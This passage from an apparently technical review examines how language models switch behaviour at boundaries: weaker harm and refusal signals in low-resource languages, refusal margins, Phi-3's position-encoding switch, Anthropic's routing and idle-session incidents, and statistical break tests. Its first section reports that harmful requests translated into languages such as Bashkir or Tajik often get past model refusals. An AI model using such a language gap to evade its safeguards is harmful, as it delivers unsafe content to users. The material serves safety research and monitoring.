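The retained share would be 100% for a language with the same direction as English, at the same length. It was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and in six of those 11 it was negative for the literal translations. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27% for literal translations and 28% for adapted ones.

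The retained share is the cosine of the angle between the English direction and the other language's direction, multiplied by the other direction's length as a fraction of the English one. Dividing the published shares by the published cosines gives lengths of about 28% to 60% of the English length. Excluding Swahili in Llama, the cosines lie between −0.15 and 0.14, so the directions are nearly at right angles to the English one. The difference between harmful and safe prompts therefore persists in these languages, and most of the loss in retained share comes from its change in direction.

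One possible reason is that the safe prompts came from different datasets for different languages. The safe Twi texts, for instance, came from a collection of parallel English and Twi texts. Subtracting their representations from those of harmful questions also captures any differences in topic or style. Because those differences vary by language, the resulting directions could differ even if a model encoded harm identically in every language.

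Oppong and colleagues also report cosines of 0.95 to 0.996 between the literal and adapted prompts, and conclude that the models represent the two sets' meanings similarly. These figures compare prompts in the same language, so they don't measure similarity to English. They are also likely to be high whatever the prompts mean, because both directions are computed by subtracting the same average for safe prompts.

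Another difficulty is that the models handled some of these languages badly. Native speakers who read the outputs found repetition, corrupted Amharic script and French replies to Twi prompts. A model that can barely parse a prompt may have no harm signal to pass on. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that broken tokenisation may distort their measurements and describe their evidence as correlational.

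Kompella and Mahajan used a better-matched design for Sarvam-30B. They paired each of 100 harmful prompts with a similar harmless one and translated both into all the languages. They call the harmful-minus-harmless direction the harm direction. At layer 11, the harm direction for English had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with those for the Indian languages, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with one another.

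Kompella and Mahajan calculated a separate refusal direction by comparing the hidden states of refused and answered requests at the point where the model gave its verdict. This direction was nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, with an average cosine of at most 0.10, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. They conclude that the model detects harm in its middle layers and produces the refusal in its late layers, and that the language gap arises in the late layers.

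Their interventions give this some support. When they added the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass through the network, the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. When they added it again for every token generated, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size. It refused only 4% of harmless requests. The harm signal can therefore cause a refusal, but apparently only by acting repeatedly while the model writes.

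Routing may explain the gap. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with harm. English shared five to seven of these with each Indian language at layer 11, but only zero to two at layer 18. They suggest that each language comes to use different experts for refusal, so one language's route can fail without affecting the others.

But two random sets of ten from 128 experts would also share about one on average, so the result at layer 18 is what one would expect if no experts there tracked harm reliably and the top ten were mostly noise. Comparing the top-ten lists from two halves of the English prompts would test this. If the halves agreed with each other but not with Hindi, the experts would be language-specific.

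Qwen3-30B-A3B showed a similar peak and fall in shared experts. It also complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages, compared with 7% in English. It does not write out its reasoning, so the finding that refusal builds up during generation comes from Sarvam-30B alone.

### Whether the studies measure the same direction

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. What Oppong and colleagues call a refusal direction is closer to what Kompella and Mahajan call a harm direction, since both papers compare harmful prompts with safe ones before the model answers.

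| Study | What the direction separates | Are the safe prompts translations of one another? | Cosine with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Harmful prompts that the model tends to refuse, and harmless ones | Yes | High in most languages |
| Oppong and colleagues | Harmful and safe prompts | No | −0.15 to 0.46 |
| Kompella and Mahajan, harm direction | Harmful and harmless prompts | Yes | About 0.90 |

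Wang and colleagues' refusal direction probably mixes harm with refusal, because they dropped harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. They describe the direction as downstream of the step where a model recognises harm, and cite other research that found that models encode harm and refusal separately.

The studies that translated their safe prompts found directions close to the English one, while the study that didn't translate them found directions far from it. This is consistent with mismatched prompts causing some of the loss, but the studies also used different languages and models. Sarvam-30B was built for Indian languages, while the models in Oppong and colleagues' study had no safety training aimed at African languages.

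Sarvam-30B's harm signal is also weaker outside English, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. At layer 11, the English direction had a length of 37.4, and those for the Indian languages had lengths of 22 to 25. Multiplying the ratio of these lengths by the cosine of 0.90 gives a retained share of roughly 53% to 60%, far more than Oppong and colleagues found. Boosting this signal restored many refusals, so its weakness could partly explain why the model had failed to refuse. Kompella and Mahajan's claim that the gap is not a failure of detection may therefore be too strong.

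In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated Wang and colleagues' analysis on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three more languages, and the results suggest that transfer is a matter of degree. The model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. At layer 30, where the English direction was most effective, the Belarusian direction was closely aligned with it, while the Bashkir direction had a cosine similarity with it of about −0.01. The Bashkir direction aligned better with English at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did so at layers 20 to 25. Examining a single layer, as Oppong and colleagues did for their main figures, could therefore miss a signal at another depth.

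Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. So the model can still refuse in Bashkir and Tajik when the signal is strong enough, which favours the idea that the signal is normally too weak. A fuller test would check whether the model still answers harmless requests in those languages. The directions that Ivanova extracted from Bashkir and Tajik had little reliable effect on refusal, even in the languages they came from. They may be poor estimates, because there were so few refusals to learn from.

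Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, favour the idea that the signal exists but does not reach the right place. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, they found connections between neurons that were active mainly during refusals. Languages that shared more of these connections with English refused more reliably. Disabling the shared connections made unsafe answers much more common, while disabling the same number of random connections made little difference.

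The intervention shows that the shared connections matter for refusal, but not that harmful prompts in other languages carry an intact signal that fails to reach those connections. Miao and colleagues base this second claim partly on a case in which a model correctly answered a general-knowledge question in one language and then complied with a harmful request in the same language. A correct answer to the question is weak evidence that the model recognised the harm in the request.

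On balance, the harm signal seems weaker and less effective in other languages that a model handles reasonably well than it is in English. For languages the model handles badly, it is not yet clear whether the signal is missing, the model understands the prompts poorly, or the measurement is poor. Measuring matched prompt pairs in both kinds of language at every layer of one model would help settle this.

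### The refusal margin as an early warning

A refusal rate records only whether the model refused, and so hides how close it came to complying. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference*, separate the decision from its margin, which they define as

*M* = *u* · *h* − *τ*

The refusal margin is *M* = *u*·*h* − *τ*, where *h* is the hidden state, *u* is a direction that scores how strongly the state points to refusal, and *τ* is a threshold. The model refuses if *M* is above zero. Suppose a harmful request has a margin of 3.0 in English and margins of 1.5, 0.4 and −0.2 in three translations. The model still refuses the first two translations, so counting refusals shows no change until the third, even though the margin has already halved at the first.

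A translation can also move the hidden state a long way without affecting the margin, if the movement is at right angles to *u*. The effect of a jump at a language boundary on refusal depends on how much of the jump lies along *u* and on the initial margin, so a large jump is not dangerous in itself.

Ahnouch and Elaachak derive the risk from these two quantities. Take an English prompt and its translation, let *m* be the average of their two margins, and let *σ* be the standard deviation of the difference between them. If the difference follows a normal distribution centred on zero, the probability that the model refuses in English but not in translation is

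Φ(−2*m*/*σ*)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. If *m* equals *σ*, the probability is 2.3%. If *m* is half as large, it is 15.9%. In the first case, a test with 20 prompts would find no failures 63% of the time, so the refusal rate would often look perfect while the margin was already thin.

The formula is probably optimistic for low-resource languages, because it assumes that translation raises the margin as often as it lowers it. Ahnouch and Elaachak tested their theory mostly on synthetic data, and on one real multilingual model.

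They also distinguish cases by whether a different *u* would help. If language and harm affect the hidden state along different directions, a new *u* can detect harm without being affected by language. If the directions overlap completely, no *u* will work, and the representation has to change. If they overlap partly, a suitable *u* exists but amplifies noise. The real model fell into this middle group, and the exact correction worsened results on new data, while a milder one did not. The same distinction matters when developers train and test monitors in several languages.

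An operator can estimate a model's refusal margin from its output probabilities. Wang and colleagues use a refusal score, which is the log-odds that the answer starts with a typical refusal word. A probability of 98% gives a score of 3.9 and 60% gives 0.4, although a model that always picks its most probable kind of opening would refuse in both cases. Each language needs its own list of refusal words, so the score works better for comparing model versions within a language than for comparing languages.

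Some evidence suggests that real failures occur near a threshold. In Wang and colleagues' study, the hidden states of harmful prompts that got past refusal lay between those of refused prompts and harmless ones. But none of these studies tracked a margin as it shrank to see whether it could be used to predict refusal failures before they began.

Whether a margin would shrink before refusals fail depends on where the operator measures it. If translation weakens the harm signal, a margin along the harm direction will shrink first. If the signal stays strong but the late layers don't turn it into a refusal, that margin will stay large while the model complies. In Sarvam-30B, where the harm and refusal directions are nearly at right angles, an operator would need to track both.

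## Switches that engineers build in: prompt length and request routing

A mixture-of-experts model learns in training where to send each token, but other switches are rules that engineers wrote. One such rule changes how a model encodes positions once the text passes 4,096 tokens, and another sends long requests to different servers. These rules have exact thresholds, but they can still cause failures that take weeks to trace.

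### Why some models have two position encodings

Many language models represent the order of their tokens with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. During attention, each token produces two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more the first token draws on the second. RoPE splits each list into pairs of numbers and rotates pair *i* of the token at position *n* by the angle

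*n* × *θᵢ*, where *θᵢ* = 10000^(−2*i*/*d*)

and *d* is the length of the list. When a query at position *m* meets a key at position *n*, only the difference between their angles, (*m* − *n*) × *θᵢ*, affects the match. Attention therefore depends on how far apart two tokens are.

Some pairs rotate much faster than others. In Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, one of the fast pairs completes a circle every 24 tokens, while the slowest takes 51,861 (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *LongRoPE2*). A training text of 2,048 tokens therefore covers less than 4% of the slowest circle. Longer texts produce angles that did not occur in training, and the model's predictions can collapse. *LongRoPE* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaMA2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 3.58 on texts of 4,096 tokens and over 10,000 on texts of 8,192.

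The usual remedy is to slow the rotation by dividing each angle by a factor *λᵢ*. This brings long texts back into the familiar range but makes neighbouring positions in short texts harder to tell apart. LongRoPE, a method from Microsoft, therefore uses two sets of factors. Ding and colleagues first searched for factors that let LLaMA2-7B handle about two million tokens, then for a set that slows the rotation less, for use on short texts.

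They also tested the extended model on short benchmarks with each set. Average accuracy was 49.3% with the long-text factors and 52.9% with the short-text ones. In a second version of the model, the figures were 47.9% and 50.8%. Because the weights and the questions were the same, this is unusually clear evidence that a regime affects answers. The effect in Phi-3 may be smaller, since its developers extended its context 32-fold rather than 512-fold.

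### What happens when a conversation crosses the threshold

Ding and colleagues present the Phi-3 models with a 128,000-token context as an application of LongRoPE. The settings file of Phi-3-mini-128k contains separate lists of short and long factors, and an original context length of 4,096 tokens. In an early version of the code, the model used the short factors until the prompt and reply together exceeded 4,096 tokens, then switched to the long factors.

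The problem was the cache, which stores the already rotated keys of earlier tokens so that the software doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. If a prompt has 4,000 tokens and the reply runs past 4,096, the software rotates new queries by the long factors, but the keys already in the cache were rotated by the short ones.

Here is an invented example. Suppose a pair has a *θ* of 0.001 radians per token, a short factor of 1 and a long factor of 4. A query at position 4,100 meets a key at position 4,000:

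- With short factors for both, the difference is 4.1 − 4.0 = 0.1 radians.
- With long factors for both, it is 1.025 − 1.0 = 0.025 radians.
- With a long factor for the query and a short one for the key, it is 1.025 − 4.0 = −2.975 radians.

Under the long factor, each token of distance adds 0.00025 radians, so −2.975 radians corresponds to a key 11,900 tokens after the query. The model attends only to earlier tokens, so it has never attended to a key in that position. The other pairs have different factors and imply different distances.

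In the thread *When input tokens < 4096 but total input+output tokens >4096* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, einsteiner1983 reported a problem at 4,096 tokens. Another user found that if a prompt was just under the limit and the reply crossed it, everything after the crossing was gibberish. A third removed the short factors altogether and no longer saw incoherent text, which suggests that the mixture of factors was the cause.

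J22, in *clarification on the usage of `short_factor` and `long_factor`*, had also concluded from tests that the two sets of factors could not be mixed. A Microsoft employee agreed and called the boundary a "point of pain", but defended the switch, saying that keeping the short factors for a reply that turned out long would probably be less reliable.

*fix_rope_scaling*, by haipingwu, repaired this in the code for the version of Phi-3 that accepts images. The software now discards the cache and recomputes every stored state with the long factors the first time a conversation crosses the threshold. Rotating the stored keys again would not have been enough, because above the first layer they also depend on earlier attention that used the short factors. Shang and colleagues found that recomputing took 124 milliseconds in Phi-3-mini, about as long as generating 16 tokens, and 614 milliseconds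 in LLaMA3-8B, or about 25 tokens.

This repair also makes the switch more silent, because the user sees at most a short pause where there used to be gibberish. The model then encodes the whole conversation differently for the rest of the reply. Shang and colleagues prepare the model by training it on short texts with the original rotation and on long texts with the rescaled one. Phi-3-mini then scored 73.6% on grade-school maths, compared with 64.7% after training with only the rescaled rotation and 78.5% before any extension. These scores come from separate short tasks, so they don't measure whether an answer changes course when a conversation crosses the threshold.

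### How serving software moves the boundary

The location of the boundary depends on the software as well as the model. vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, chooses the factors when the server starts, so they don't switch during a conversation. If the operator allows more than 4,096 tokens, vLLM uses the long factors for every request and logs a warning that the model may perform worse on shorter sequences. For llama.cpp, another program for running models, liuwei-git (2024) also made the choice depend only on the configured context size.

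| Software | Factors for a 500-token prompt | What happens after token 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Early Phi-3 code | Short | New tokens get long factors, stored keys keep short ones |
| Repaired code | Short | The software recomputes everything with long factors |
| vLLM with a limit of 4,096 | Short | The conversation cannot continue |
| vLLM with a higher limit | Long | Nothing changes |

With vLLM, the boundary therefore lies between servers instead of within a conversation. Two servers with the same weights can encode the same 500-token prompt differently because their operators set different limits. Varying the prompt length on either server would not reveal the difference.

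Other users' requests can also affect how a prompt is encoded, because servers often process several requests together as a batch. Microsoft confirmed in *Continue the discussion* (J22) that the early Phi-3 code applied the long factors to every sequence in a batch that contained both long and short ones, and said that it did not support such batches. A short prompt could therefore get one encoding by itself and another when batched with a long prompt.

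raghavgg reported in *Phi-4-Mini giving garbage outputs* that a later model, Phi-4-mini, produced garbage on long prompts when several ran in parallel, but not when they ran one after another. Testing one prompt at a time would therefore have missed the problem. Microsoft suggested copying the long factors over the short ones as a possible workaround. That would make the two regimes identical, so Microsoft probably suspected the switch between them.

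Newer methods can replace the jump with a gradual change. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original rotation for nearby tokens and rescales it for distant ones by a factor that depends on the current length. It processes short inputs exactly as the base model does. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, the method beat the strongest alternative by 2.0 to 4.8 points in three Qwen3 models. A gradual change may disrupt the model less, but it gives testers no single threshold to test around.

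### Short requests on long-context servers

Request routing, the choice of which server handles a request, happens before any model processes the text. In August 2025, a routing error lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers on 5 August. It had configured those servers for an upcoming one-million-token context window. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to those servers, and the share of affected requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

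The routing was also "sticky": a server that had handled one request was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Some users therefore had one bad answer after another while others had no problem, so their reports conflicted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

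Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August, while the first was still active. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, they caused odd characters or broken code in some outputs and a tendency to select lower-quality responses. Each bug produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates" (Anthropic, quoted in InfoQ, 2025), so the reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic also had trouble distinguishing the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and began investigating only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent.

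Even then, it took time to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, listed two resolved bugs on 9 September. Three days later, Anthropic added Claude Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug. The postmortem of 17 September describes three bugs.

Anthropic reported worse answers but no measurements of hidden states, so the incident is evidence only that behaviour changed with the server. The long-context servers may have used different position factors, as a vLLM server for Phi-3 would, but the report does not establish this. The incident also differs from a regime switch at an input boundary, because two identical short requests could go to different types of server. For the same reason, a test that varied only the prompt could not have located the cause.

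### A change after an hour of inactivity

A session's history can also trigger a switch. In spring 2026, Claude Code users again complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, one of which depended on how long a session had been idle.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made previous edits. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a rule to save time and money when a user returned after more than an hour. By then the cache had expired and the server would have to reprocess the conversation anyway, so the software was supposed to remove old reasoning once and then continue as normal. Because of a bug, it removed all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even reasoning from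 the current turn disappeared. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools.

The user saw the full conversation on the screen, but the model received it with parts missing. Because the input itself changed, the incident is not evidence about how a model encodes a given text. It does show how a threshold outside the text can split sessions into two groups that behave differently.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the software displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

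The other two changes affected different users at different times. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, and on 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm from that instruction, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one test. Together, the three changes looked like a general but inconsistent decline.

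### Listing, logging and testing built-in switches

Engineers can test a built-in switch with better controls than a learned one. They can run the same 500-token prompt with the short factors and again with the long ones, as Ding and colleagues did with their benchmarks, so any consistent difference in the answers comes from the switch. Research on digit boundaries relies on imperfect controls because nobody can make a model encode 100 as a two-digit number.

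Testing prompts on both sides of a length threshold can still miss a failure. Phi-3 could produce coherent text from a 3,000-token prompt and from a 5,000-token one, and fail only when a reply crossed the threshold between them. A test for a length switch should therefore include conversations that cross the threshold, run both alone and in a batch with longer ones. For Claude Code, the equivalent test would be a session that someone leaves for over an hour and then continues for several turns.

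Switches can also interact, as the display change and the idle-session bug did. Ten independent on-off settings have 1,024 combinations, too many to test thoroughly before every release. Anthropic responded partly by planning tests that more closely resemble real use. It said more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt and release riskier changes gradually.

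To find problems in combinations of settings that nobody tests, an operator can log which settings handled each request. Suppose 0.8% of 100,000 requests go to the wrong type of server, where the error rate is 20% instead of 10%. The overall error rate rises by 0.08 points, from 10% to 10.08%, which is less than its normal random variation of about 0.09 points. But if the log records the type of server, the operator can compare the 800 misrouted requests with the rest and see a gap of 10 points, more than nine times the random variation expected in a group of 800. This assumes the operator can tell which answers are wrong, for instance by grading all of them automatically.

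The log has to record what actually ran, which can differ from what the settings file specifies. J22 noticed that an early version of the Phi-3 code had probably never used its long factors, even though they were in the settings file. Anthropic's misrouted requests likewise went to servers meant for other traffic. Useful fields would include the server's configured context limit, the position factors in use, the total token count, the version of the system prompt, and whether the software recomputed the cache or removed part of the conversation.

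A provider could also return these fields to customers with each answer. It cannot log such a field for a learned switch until someone has found the boundary.

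## Finding a boundary by varying the input step by step

Researchers usually find a learned boundary with a sweep. They change one property of the input step by step, keep the rest of the prompt fixed, and look for a point where the model's hidden states or answers change abruptly. Some networks consist of separate pieces whose borders researchers can calculate from the weights without a sweep, but these borders are far too common to mark regime switches.

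### Networks made of linear pieces

The pieces come from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Here is an invented network with one input and two such units:

*f(x)* = max(0, *x* − 1) + 2 × max(0, *x* − 3)

Below 1, both units give 0, so *f(x)* = 0. Between 1 and 3, only the first is active, and *f(x)* = *x* − 1. Above 3, both are active, and *f(x)* = 3*x* − 7. Larger networks work the same way. Each combination of active units corresponds to a region *r* of the input space, and everywhere in that region the network computes

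*A_r x* + *b_r*

with one fixed matrix *A_r* and one fixed vector *b_r*. Mathematicians call such a function piecewise affine. At a border the formula changes, but the output does not jump. In the example, the formulas on both sides of 3 give the value 2.

Borders between linear regions are also common. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in a network with random weights, the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of units. In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, a line crossed about as many regions as the network had units, both before and after training.

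Two neighbouring regions differ by a single unit switching on or off, so they usually compute almost the same thing. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022), which calls these regions polytopes, tested whether borders cluster where meaning changes. In an image classifier, borders were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. But when the researchers scaled up the classifier's hidden states, its classification often changed in places with few borders. Border density is therefore a weak guide to changes in behaviour.

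In language models, the mismatch is larger. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the hidden states of two prompts after the first layer and fed the model 50 mixtures of them, in even steps from one to the other. When the prompts had different endings, such as "was very" and "was in", the output typically stayed almost constant except for one jump. Over the same path, hundreds or thousands of the units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign, so a single jump in the output went with many border crossings. The jumps got sharper with training and with model size, though all the models studied were small and Gemma did not show the pattern.

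Modern transformers fit the piecewise description only loosely. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, applied it to the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every token separately. Each token almost surely falls into a different region. The units in current models are also smooth, so a token belongs to a region only with some probability. Attention complicates the description further because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a whole model can be rewritten as a nearly exact linear system, but only for one input sequence at a time. If every prompt has its own formula, a change of formula is not enough to distinguish a regime switch from an ordinary change of wording.

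### Testing a boundary at a known place

The idea of separate pieces is still useful on a larger scale. Instead of calculating a network's exact regions, researchers can fit simple curves to measurements from a sweep and test whether two pieces describe them better than one. For a suspected boundary *b*, the usual model is

*y(t)* = *α* + *β*(*t* − *b*) + *γC(t)* + *δ*(*t* − *b*)*C(t)* + error

Here *y(t)* is the measurement at the value *t*, such as an error rate or the distance of a hidden state from a fixed reference state. *C(t)* is 0 below *b* and 1 at or above *b*. The coefficient *β* is the slope before the boundary, *γ* is the size of the jump, and *δ* is the change in slope.

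Take these invented distances for the numbers 96 to 103:

0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.48, 0.51, 0.54, 0.57

The first four distances rise by 0.02 per step, so their line would reach 0.28 at 100. The measured value there is 0.48, which gives a jump *γ* of 0.20. From 100 onwards the distances rise by 0.03 per step, so the change in slope *δ* is 0.01. A test that the economist Gregory Chow described in 1960 then shows whether fitting separate lines reduces the squared error by more than chance would.

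Running the same regression at control points shows how much of the jump is due to the extra digit. At 200, the number is also round and its first digit also changes, but it gains no digit. If *γ* were 0.15 there, only about 0.05 of the jump at 100 could be attributed to the extra digit.

Running the same prompt again produces practically the same hidden state, so repeated runs don't measure the uncertainty. The relevant variation is between sentences, so a researcher should count each sentence as one observation. Measuring only the distance from a reference state can also miss a jump, because the hidden state can change and still end up just as far from the reference as before. Cacioli's regression avoided this problem by using the distances between all pairs of numbers.

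### Searching when the place is unknown

A researcher who doesn't know where a boundary lies can repeat the test at every candidate point and keep the one with the strongest result. This search makes a false alarm much more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Tests at neighbouring points overlap, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%.

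The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out corrected thresholds in 1993. For a single coefficient and a search over the middle 70% of the series, the test statistic must exceed a little under 9, compared with 3.84 when the researcher names the point in advance. The researcher can also set a threshold by simulation, fitting a smooth curve, generating thousands of artificial series from it with realistic noise but no break, and scanning each one in the same way. The largest result from the real series must then exceed 95% of the largest results from the artificial ones. A third option is to search for the boundary with half of the prompt wordings and test it on the other half.

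A series may also have several breaks. If a model switches methods at seven digits and switches back at nine, the averages on the two sides of any single point may be nearly equal. In 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method that estimates several breaks together and tests whether each additional break improves the fit enough to include it.

In their counting study, a large search of this kind, Dai and Fan lengthened the row of identical letters one letter at a time. For each possible cutoff length, they fitted one rate of exact answers up to that length and another beyond it, then chose the cutoff that made the observed results most likely. They accepted a boundary only if two rates fit the results better than a single rate after a penalty for the extra parameters.

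Every model with a clear result had a boundary, with a median of 50 items and a maximum of 627. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth of the boundary value. Fitting the whole record mattered because the first wrong answer was an isolated slip in 284 of 296 measurements, and stopping there would have put the boundary too low.

The fitted boundary was much more stable than the individual answers. In nine models, repeated scans of the transition varied by 0.7% to 6% of the boundary value. Scans that started from short rows varied more, and a single scan could differ from the others by 20% to 30%. The uncertainty calculated from one scan was therefore too small. Changing the rest of the prompt moved the boundary even more. One model counted letters up to 89 when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs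 (§). Each boundary therefore applies only to a specific combination of model and prompt design.

### Making the two sides comparable

Even a well-tested jump does not identify its cause. Social scientists face the same problem when a rule applies only above a threshold, such as a scholarship for everyone with a certain exam score. Students just below and just above that score should be much alike, so a jump in their later results is probably an effect of the scholarship. This method is called regression discontinuity, and *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) gives its standard formula:

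*τ* = lim(*x*↓*c*) E[*Y* | *X* = *x*] − lim(*x*↑*c*) E[*Y* | *X* = *x*]

Here *c* is the threshold, *X* is the exam score and *Y* is the later result. The effect *τ* is the average result just above the threshold minus the average just below it.

Unlike the earlier regression, the method explicitly requires everything else that affects *Y* to change smoothly at *c*. Prompts often violate this condition. At 100, for example, several properties of a number change in one step. Similarly, if most prompts above 4,096 tokens are contracts and most shorter ones are emails, a jump in errors could come from the type of document rather than its length. A matched sweep would keep the question and document the same and vary only the amount of irrelevant text around the document.

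In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) checked their inputs for such differences. They gave 12 models engineering problems in which a load or speed lay a set percentage above or below the physical limit, and counted how often the models rejected the impossible ones. The stated load or speed alone separated possible from impossible problems with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.57. In an earlier set of problems, the AUROC was 0.94 to 1.00, so a model could have passed by reacting only to the size of the number.

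With the better-matched problems, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected none of the six steel beams loaded 0.03% beyond collapse and all six loaded 0.1% beyond it. It wrongly rejected none of the 30 sound beams in that sweep. Yang and Wang do not call this apparently sharp boundary a general threshold, because the model accepted some larger violations in other sets of problems. The wording of the task also mattered. When Claude Opus 5 had to give a full answer, it rejected only one of the 20 overloaded beams in the main set. On a new set, it rejected every impossible design when asked only whether the load or speed was feasible, including designs that it accepted in full answers.

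*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses regression discontinuity to measure what happens when a piece of text becomes two tokens instead of one. Many tokenisers build their vocabulary from a ranked list and stop at a preset size, such as 32,000 entries. The paper compares entries just before and just after that cutoff, which have similar frequencies even though only the first group get their own tokens. Comparing all one-token words with all two-token words would be misleading, because tokenisers tend to keep common words whole.

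In a model with 57 million parameters, having its own token raised a string's log-probability by 2.88, making the string about 17 times as likely. In a model with 850 million parameters, the factor was about 2.7. The estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 entries around the cutoff and settled with at least 1,000 on each side. Sweeps over short numbers can't meet that standard, because there are only nine positive whole numbers below 10, so they have to rely more on the assumed shape of the curve. The study measured how readily a model produces a string, not how it encodes the string when reading it.

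Crossing some thresholds changes the chance of a switch without guaranteeing one. Suppose crossing a length limit raises the share of requests on long-context servers from 10% to 60% and the error rate by 2 percentage points. If the limit affects errors only through the choice of server, moving a request to a long-context server raises its error rate by 2 ÷ 0.5, or 4 percentage points. This estimate applies only to requests whose server depends on the limit.

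An effect is harder to estimate when the threshold is unknown. *Bayesian regression discontinuity design with unknown cutoff* (2024) estimates the threshold and the effect together, and compares the results with those of a standard method that is given the threshold to gauge the extra uncertainty.

### Comparing whole distributions of output

All these tests track a single number, such as a distance or an error rate. Arnold and colleagues instead compare whole distributions of text, so they don't need to decide beforehand what kind of change to look for. They adapted the method from physics, where it helps detect transitions such as freezing.

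For each point between two neighbouring values of *t*, they average the model's output distributions over the *L* values to the left and over the *L* values to the right. Call the two averages *P* and *Q*. One common measure of the difference is the total variation distance:

*TV* = ½ Σ |*P(x)* − *Q(x)*|

The sum is over all possible outputs *x*. Another measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the routing comparison, computed on output probabilities instead of the experts' shares. Both range from 0 to 1, and a peak in either marks a possible boundary.

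As an invented example, let a model answer yes or no to a question about a delivery of *t* boxes, where the correct answer doesn't depend on *t*. From 96 to 103 boxes, the probability of "yes" is

0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.13, 0.52, 0.50, 0.53, 0.51

With two values on each side, the scan gives:

| Point between | Average on the left | Average on the right | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
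| 97 and 98 | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.01 | 0.000 |
| 98 and 99 | 0.115 | 0.325 | 0.21 | 0.048 |
| 99 and 100 | 0.120 | 0.510 | 0.39 | 0.134 |
| 100 and 101 | 0.325 | 0.515 | 0.19 | 0.027 |
| 101 and 102 | 0.510 | 0.520 | 0.01 | 0.000 |

With only two possible answers, total variation is the difference between the averages. Both measures peak between 99 and 100, but the Jensen-Shannon peak stands out more clearly from its neighbours. Arnold and colleagues saw the same in real scans.

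Wider windows smooth out noise and reduce the effect of a single odd value, such as an unusual answer for a round number, but they make the boundary's location less precise.

### The link to Fisher information

Fisher information measures how sensitively a probability distribution responds to a small change in a parameter. For a yes-or-no answer with probability *p*, it is

*F* = (d*p*/d*t*)² ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*))

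When a scan compares single neighbouring values a small step *s* apart, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their output distributions is approximately *F s*² ÷ 8, using natural logarithms, where *F* is the Fisher information with respect to the input. Peaks in the divergence therefore roughly mark the inputs where the output distribution is most sensitive to small changes. Total variation shrinks in proportion to *s* rather than *s*².

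The formula also implies that the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives more weight to a change in probability when the output is rare. A rise from 50% to 51% and a rise from 1% to 2% both have a total variation of 0.01, but the second contributes about 17 times as much to the divergence. The divergence is therefore better than total variation for detecting changes in a rare output, such as a harmful reply, provided that there are enough samples to estimate the small probabilities. When the input is a whole number, the step cannot be smaller than 1, so a scan can only approximate the Fisher information, which is defined in the limit of ever smaller steps.

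### Peaks at 42 and 2021

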